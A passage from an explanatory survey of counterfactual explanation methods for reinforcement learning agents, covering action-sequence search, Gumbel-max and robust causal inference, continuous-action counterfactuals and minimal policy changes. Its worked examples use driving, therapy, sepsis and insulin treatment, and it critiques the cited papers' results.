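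To enforce the limit, Tsirtsis and colleagues enlarge the state to a pair, the original state and the number of actions changed so far. They then work backwards from the end of the run. Let h(s, r, c) be the best return from state s with r steps left and c changes still allowed. It is the larger of two quantities:

- for the recorded action a: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′) h(s′, r − 1, c)
- for the best other action a: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′) h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

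P(s′) is the probability of the next state s′ given the randomness in the recorded run. In this example, this probability is always 0 or 1. When c is 0, only the recorded action remains.

| Seconds left | Gap | Best return, no changes left | Best return, one change left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Short | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | Long | −99 | 1, by braking now |
| 3 | Long | −98 | 2, by keeping speed now and braking next |

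With one change allowed, the agent should have braked in second 2, for a return of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Braking in second 1 would have been wasted, and braking in second 3 would have been too late. A second change would not raise the return. The computation grows with the square of the number of states and linearly with the number of actions, steps and permitted changes.

### Inferring the luck of a run

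In most environments, a recorded transition reveals only part of the randomness that produced it. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore use the *Gumbel-max model*, which gives every possible next state s the score log P(s) + Uₛ, where P(s) is its ordinary transition probability and Uₛ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. The state with the highest score comes next. They draw 1,000 sets of noise that would have produced the recorded transition, apply each set to an altered state and action, and count how often each next state has the highest score.

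Because the luck remains partly uncertain, the algorithm returns a policy for the altered run, and each possible course of the run can produce a different explanation. In tests on an artificial process with 20 states, the number of distinct explanations grew quickly with k when transitions were very uncertain, so Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend a low k in that case.

They also applied the method to the records of 73 people with depression, who had each attended 10 to 20 weekly therapy sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was one of 11 session themes. In place of a plausibility term, a reward of minus infinity kept the search from recommending a theme at any severity where no therapist had used it.

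With three changes allowed, the expected outcome improved by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. Tsirtsis and colleagues take this as a sign that most therapists had chosen almost the best themes, although the ban on untried themes also limits how much improvement the search can find. For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The algorithm replaced some sessions on cognitive restructuring, which teaches patients to question negative thoughts, with behavioural activation, which gets them to take up activities again. It did so mainly when the depression had begun to worsen. A clinical psychologist who worked on the original trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard when symptoms are severe.

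### Continuous states

Vital signs and distances take continuous values, so a table of states no longer works. In *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023) use causal models in which only one value of the noise could have produced each recorded transition. The noise is then known exactly, so the altered run is deterministic.

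The model predicts the next state and a scale for the error. The noise is the actual error divided by that scale. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 28 metres after a second at constant speed, with a scale of 2 metres, and the recorded gap is 24 metres. The noise is then (24 − 28) / 2 = −2. If the model predicts 34 metres after braking, with a scale of 1 metre, the same noise gives a counterfactual gap of 34 − 2 × 1 = 32 metres.

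Finding the best sequence is harder with continuous states than with discrete ones. Two different sequences almost never lead to the same state, so the algorithm cannot reuse results from a table. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the problem is NP-hard. They use A\*, a search algorithm that extends the most promising partial sequence first, ranking each one by the reward collected so far plus an upper limit on the reward still to come. They derive this limit by assuming that similar patients who receive the same treatment, with the same chance events, develop similarly. Under this assumption, the search always finds the best sequence, although in the worst case it has to try them all. For runs of 12 steps with three changes allowed, there are more than 3 million sequences, but A\* took about as much work as searching a full tree with 7,355 end points.

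Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez tested the method on the records of 15,992 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Each step covered four hours, and each action was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was higher when a standard score for organ failure was lower. With three changes allowed, the median patient's total reward improved by only 5%, and 176 patients improved by at least 15%. They conclude that most treatment was close to the best possible, even in hindsight. The result supports this only for small corrections, since at least seven of each patient's treatment decisions had to stay the same, though they did find that each further change brought less improvement.

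The method also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the patient's health. If doctors gave higher doses to patients who looked sicker than their recorded values indicated, the model would attribute some of the poor outcomes to the doses.

### When several causal models fit the data

Suppose that at a certain gap, keeping speed ends in a collision in 50 of 100 cases and braking in 30. The agent kept its speed and crashed. If braking fails only in cases where keeping speed also fails, braking would have prevented 20 of the 50 crashes, or 40%. If braking fails only in cases where keeping speed is safe, it would have prevented all 50. Both causal models produce the same collision rates for each action, so they can't be distinguished from recorded runs, however many there are. The Gumbel-max model gives 40%.

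*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* calculates the whole range, here 40% to 100%, and narrows it with two assumptions. *Counterfactual stability*, which the Gumbel-max model also satisfies, lets another outcome replace the recorded one only if the altered action makes it more likely relative to the recorded one. *Counterfactual monotonicity* means that the recorded outcome cannot be less likely than usual in the altered run. Since the car crashed, the probability of a crash after braking must be at least its usual 30%, which narrows the range to between 40% and 70%.

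*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* gives formulas for these limits, and computing them is 4 to 251 times as fast as sampling from the Gumbel-max model. It then looks for a robust policy, the one with the highest return under the least favourable probabilities within the limits. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, this worst-case return averaged 1,660, against −85 for policies based on the Gumbel-max model. The robust policies also had higher worst-case returns in the other four tests, but this was to be expected, because only they were designed to maximise that measure. In one sepsis run that had ended badly, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. Where the robust policy cannot guarantee an improvement, it tends to repeat the recorded actions, so a user learns only that no change would reliably have helped.

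The transition probabilities are usually estimates. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, replace each estimate with a confidence interval and look for changes that work for every probability in the intervals and every causal model that satisfies the two assumptions. In their formulation, the user sets a target return, and the algorithm finds the fewest changes that reach it in expectation, even in the worst case. This is closer to Wachter's method, which also fixes the output and minimises the distance.

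In one example, an agent in a grid walks into a fire. With one change, it turns back towards the start and avoids the fire on most of the possible paths, but never reaches the goal. With two changes, it reaches the goal on over 60% of the possible paths. The number of changes needed therefore depends on which better outcome the user has in mind. With the Gumbel-max model, the algorithm often found too few changes, so its advice might not have worked.

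Lally and colleagues compare their result to an *actual cause*, which is a set of actions where changing the whole set would have changed the outcome, but changing only part of it would not. Identifying an actual cause requires knowing the causal model and exactly which random events occurred. They know neither, so they settle for a change that improves the expected outcome in every model they allow.

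All of these methods also depend on the altered run staying similar enough to the recorded one. If the car had taken a different road, we couldn't use the recorded behavior of the car ahead to infer the traffic there. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that as the two runs diverge, the recorded run may stop influencing the altered one, and the analysis is then no longer about the recorded run. They measure this influence by comparing counterfactual probabilities with ordinary transition probabilities, and restrict the search to paths where enough influence remains. The restriction can reduce the achievable return, but they still found policies that were optimal or nearly so.

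### Continuous actions

A count of changed actions is of little use for insulin doses, since almost every dose in an altered run would differ slightly. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* instead measures the distance between the recorded actions aᵢ and the altered actions aᵢ′ as

D = Σ |aᵢ − aᵢ′| / (|aᵢ| + δ)

where δ is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. Wachter's distance divides a change by the feature's spread in the data, whereas this one divides it by the size of the recorded action. With δ at 0.001, an extra 0.05 units of insulin adds about 0.5 to the distance if the recorded dose was 0.1 units, and 50 if it was zero. The choice of δ therefore largely determines how readily the search adds a dose where there was none.

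The method searches for a run from the same starting state that has a higher return G and a small distance D from the recorded run. In practice it maximises G − λD, so a large gain in return can outweigh large changes. It uses TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. TD3 trains one network to pick actions and two others to estimate their Q-values, and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating them. The algorithm changes the reward only at the end of each simulated run, when it subtracts λD. Training produces a new policy that can generate altered runs for many recorded ones.

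As printed, the algorithm gives its networks only the current state, not the recorded actions. If two recorded runs pass through the same state with different doses, the new policy cannot stay close to both. Shuyang Dong, who helped develop the method, writes in AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) that subtracting the distance only at the end of a run gives the policy little feedback about individual actions, especially in long runs.

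Some actions may have to follow a rule, such as a doctor's prescription of 0.03 units of insulin per step whenever blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. The method removes the states where such a rule applies from the learning problem. When the simulated patient enters one, the rule sets the dose until glucose is back to at least 100 mg/dL, and then the new policy resumes. This serves the same purpose as DiCE's list of features that must not change. In the paper's example, an altered hour of treatment follows this rule and raises the return from 12.8 to 13.7, at a distance of 1.13.

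The tests used an insulin simulator and Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. Each recorded run had 20 steps, which for insulin meant one hour. The method succeeded on a run if at least one of a fixed number of attempts had a higher return. The lander results were:

| Method | One level of gravity | Three levels of gravity |
|---|---|---|
| All actions free | 81% | 82% |
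| Original policy takes over at low sideways speed | 65% | 54% |
| Zero action at low sideways speed | 31% | 42% |
| Running the original policy again | 61% | 50% |

The test was easy, as the last row shows. Rerunning the original policy from the same starting state beat the recorded run at least half the time, perhaps because the policy no longer picked its actions partly at random. The method uses no causal model, so when the simulator has random events, an altered run can also beat the recorded one by luck.

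The paper describes the third version as slightly worse than running the original policy again, but at one level of gravity its success rate was only half that of the rerun. AIhub's figure of more than 50–80% of test cases doesn't fit that version either. For insulin, all three versions did better than rerunning the original policy, and the fixed dose did little harm. The paper suggests that a dose acts slowly and for a long time, while a change of thrust acts at once and soon wears off. The test sets had only 18 recorded runs for insulin and 12 for the lander.

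### The smallest change to a policy

The search can also vary the policy itself. Deshmukh and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, look for the smallest change to a policy that would give it a chosen average return, either higher or lower than its current one. Their method, COUNTERPOL, minimises

|J(π) − R| + k · KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where π₀ is the original policy, π the altered one, J(π) its average return and R the target return.

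| | Wachter | COUNTERPOL |
|---|---|---|
| What the search varies | The input | The policy's weights |
| What stays fixed | The model's weights | The environment and its rewards |
| Target term | Squared error of the output | Absolute error of the average return |
| Distance term | Sum of changes, each divided by the feature's MAD | KL divergence between the two policies |
| Balance between the terms | λ on the target term, which rises during the search | k on the distance term, with a reference policy that moves |
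| Cost of one step | One evaluation of the model and its gradient | Several complete runs in the environment |

In a single state, the KL divergence is the sum over all actions of π₀(a) log[π₀(a)/π(a)]. It is zero if the policies agree, and it depends on the direction of the change. If the original policy brakes with probability 0.001 and the altered one with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.69. For the reverse change it is 2.76, because the divergence is large when the altered policy almost never takes an action that the original often took.

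COUNTERPOL averages the divergence over the states that the altered policy visits. A large change in a rare state, such as an emergency stop, adds very little to the distance, and a change in states that neither policy visits adds nothing. A distance between weights could instead be small even when the policy's actions change everywhere, since a tiny change to one weight can have that effect.

The gradient of the target term is the ordinary policy gradient, which reinforcement learning uses to raise the return. COUNTERPOL reverses its sign when the return is above the target, so the same procedure can also lower the return toward the target.

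### The moving reference

The distance term can stop the search long before it reaches the target. Deshmukh and colleagues therefore replace the reference π₀ with the current policy after every ten updates, or every five in one environment. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in each stage of the search, but no longer measures its distance from the original policy.

Suppose the return rises by 1 for every unit the policy moves, the divergence is half the square of the distance moved, and the target is 1 above the current return. With k at 10, the loss for a move of x is (1 − x) + 5x², which is lowest at x = 0.1. If the reference moves there and the search restarts, the policy can move another 0.1, and it reaches the target after ten such stages. The divergences of the ten stages add up to only 0.05, but the divergence between the original and final policies is 0.5. Lowering k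 to 1, which would correspond to Wachter's procedure of raising λ, would also have reached the target, with the penalty still measured from the original policy.

The moving reference also connects the method to *trust-region* training, a family of algorithms, including PPO, that raise the return in stages and limit how far the policy can move in each. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if R is the highest possible return, minimising their loss is the same as maximising J(π) − k · KL(πᵢ ‖ π), where πᵢ is the policy from the previous stage. This is the trust-region objective with a penalty in place of a strict limit. They present the result as a new way to look at training. It also means that with the highest possible target, COUNTERPOL continues the agent's training, and nothing in the procedure favours an explanation over an ordinary improvement.

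### Results in five environments

Deshmukh and colleagues tested their search in three simple control tasks, using policies from three points in training and giving each policy three target returns. In CartPole, for example, the altered versions of a policy with a return of 500 had average returns of 56, 246 and 452 for targets of 50, 250 and 450. This shows that the search can reach its targets, but every finished search ends near its target because the algorithm stops only once the return is close enough. The results table lists returns and the number of reference updates, but not how far the altered policies are from the originals, so it does not show that the changes were small.

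Deshmukh and colleagues also report that policies needed fewer updates to reach nearby targets, but their figures include clear exceptions. A CartPole policy with a return of 368 needed about 1,340 updates to reach 250 but only 108 to reach 50. In Acrobot, a policy with a return of −147 needed an average of 44 updates to reach −120 and 18 to reach −80.

In the other two tasks, changing the target return changed how the agent moved. A Lunar Lander agent with an average return of 50 descended slowly at first, fell quickly from halfway down and landed near the right-hand flag. With a target of 100, the altered agent descended evenly and landed further left, between the flags. With a target of 150, it also slowed down before landing. With a target of 0, it fell freely and landed outside the flags. In BipedalWalker, the original agent walked with its right leg kneeling. With a higher target, the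 altered agent walked upright and faster. With a lower target, it knelt more, dragged itself along and sometimes fell.

These comparisons are easy to follow, but Deshmukh and colleagues drew the conclusions themselves from a few recorded runs and did not test them on other people. Many other policies may have an average return of 100. Some might land as far to the right as the original but use less fuel, so a target return does not determine which fault the search will correct.

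### What an altered run or policy explains

Finding a better sequence of actions reveals more about the task than about the agent. In the three-second example, the search uses the recorded actions, the rewards and the causal model, but not the policy, so it would return the same sequence if a human driver had taken those actions. Suppose the car ahead brakes in only 2% of seconds. With a long gap and two seconds left, keeping speed has an expected return of 1.96, against 1 for braking, if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Keeping speed was therefore the right decision, and the crash was bad luck. The counterfactual shows when the agent could have prevented the crash, but not why it kept its speed.

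One reply is that people often want exactly this after a failure. A doctor reviewing a patient's treatment may care more about which dose to reconsider than about why it was chosen. To learn about the agent as well, a developer could compare the policy's Q-values for the original and altered actions. If the Q-values correctly ranked braking below keeping speed at that moment, the crash was bad luck, but if they overestimated the return from keeping speed, the developer has found a mistake in the agent.

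The altered run can also include the agent's later decisions. Saulières describes a method by Alabdulkarim and Riedl in which the user proposes one or more actions and the agent's policy continues the run. Comparing this run with the original shows how the agent would have responded, and separate models predict the effect on each type of reward. For tasks with several agents, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* splits an action's effect into a part due to the agents' later actions and a part due to the environment. If most of the effect comes from later actions, the explanation reveals more about the agents than about the task.

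The policy trained with TD3 offers less insight into the original agent because its networks start from random weights. They are connected to the original only through the recorded actions and, in one version, the states where the original policy takes over. COUNTERPOL starts from the original policy's weights, so habits such as the kneeling walk can carry over to the altered version. It also comes closer to Gajcin's example of a car that would have braked had it preferred safety to speed, because a developer could set a target for a separate safety score. But COUNTERPOL produces a policy that behaves differently, and the developer still has to work out what the difference shows about the original.

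A changed policy is also hard to present. Nobody can read the difference between two sets of network weights, and videos show the policy's behavior only in the situations they happen to capture. The problem is smaller when the policy is a table with an explicit list of states, because a user can read which choices changed. In this setting, Kobialka, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Strategies for Markov Decision Processes*, look for the smallest modification to a strategy that would make a wanted outcome likely enough. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) instead alters the scenario that the planner faces, not its strategy.

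For neural networks, a more specific target may help. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai et al., 2026) proposes replacing the return with a *behavior measure*, a number for how strongly a policy shows a pattern of actions. One example could be the average probability of braking hard near cyclists, calculated over a fixed set of observations. Rachum et al. argue that explanations of single actions miss such patterns. If a music service plays the same song for 10% of requests, each choice may be reasonable and only the frequency needs explaining. A behavior measure has a gradient and requires no new runs, so the target term would take much less computation than COUNTERPOL's.

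Rachum and colleagues have not built this version. It could also give a trivial answer, because the smallest change that makes an agent brake less near cyclists may simply be to brake less near cyclists. Side effects, such as less braking near pedestrians or a lower return, would then be more informative. A developer could find them by running the original and altered policies on the same recorded states and listing the states where their action probabilities differ most.
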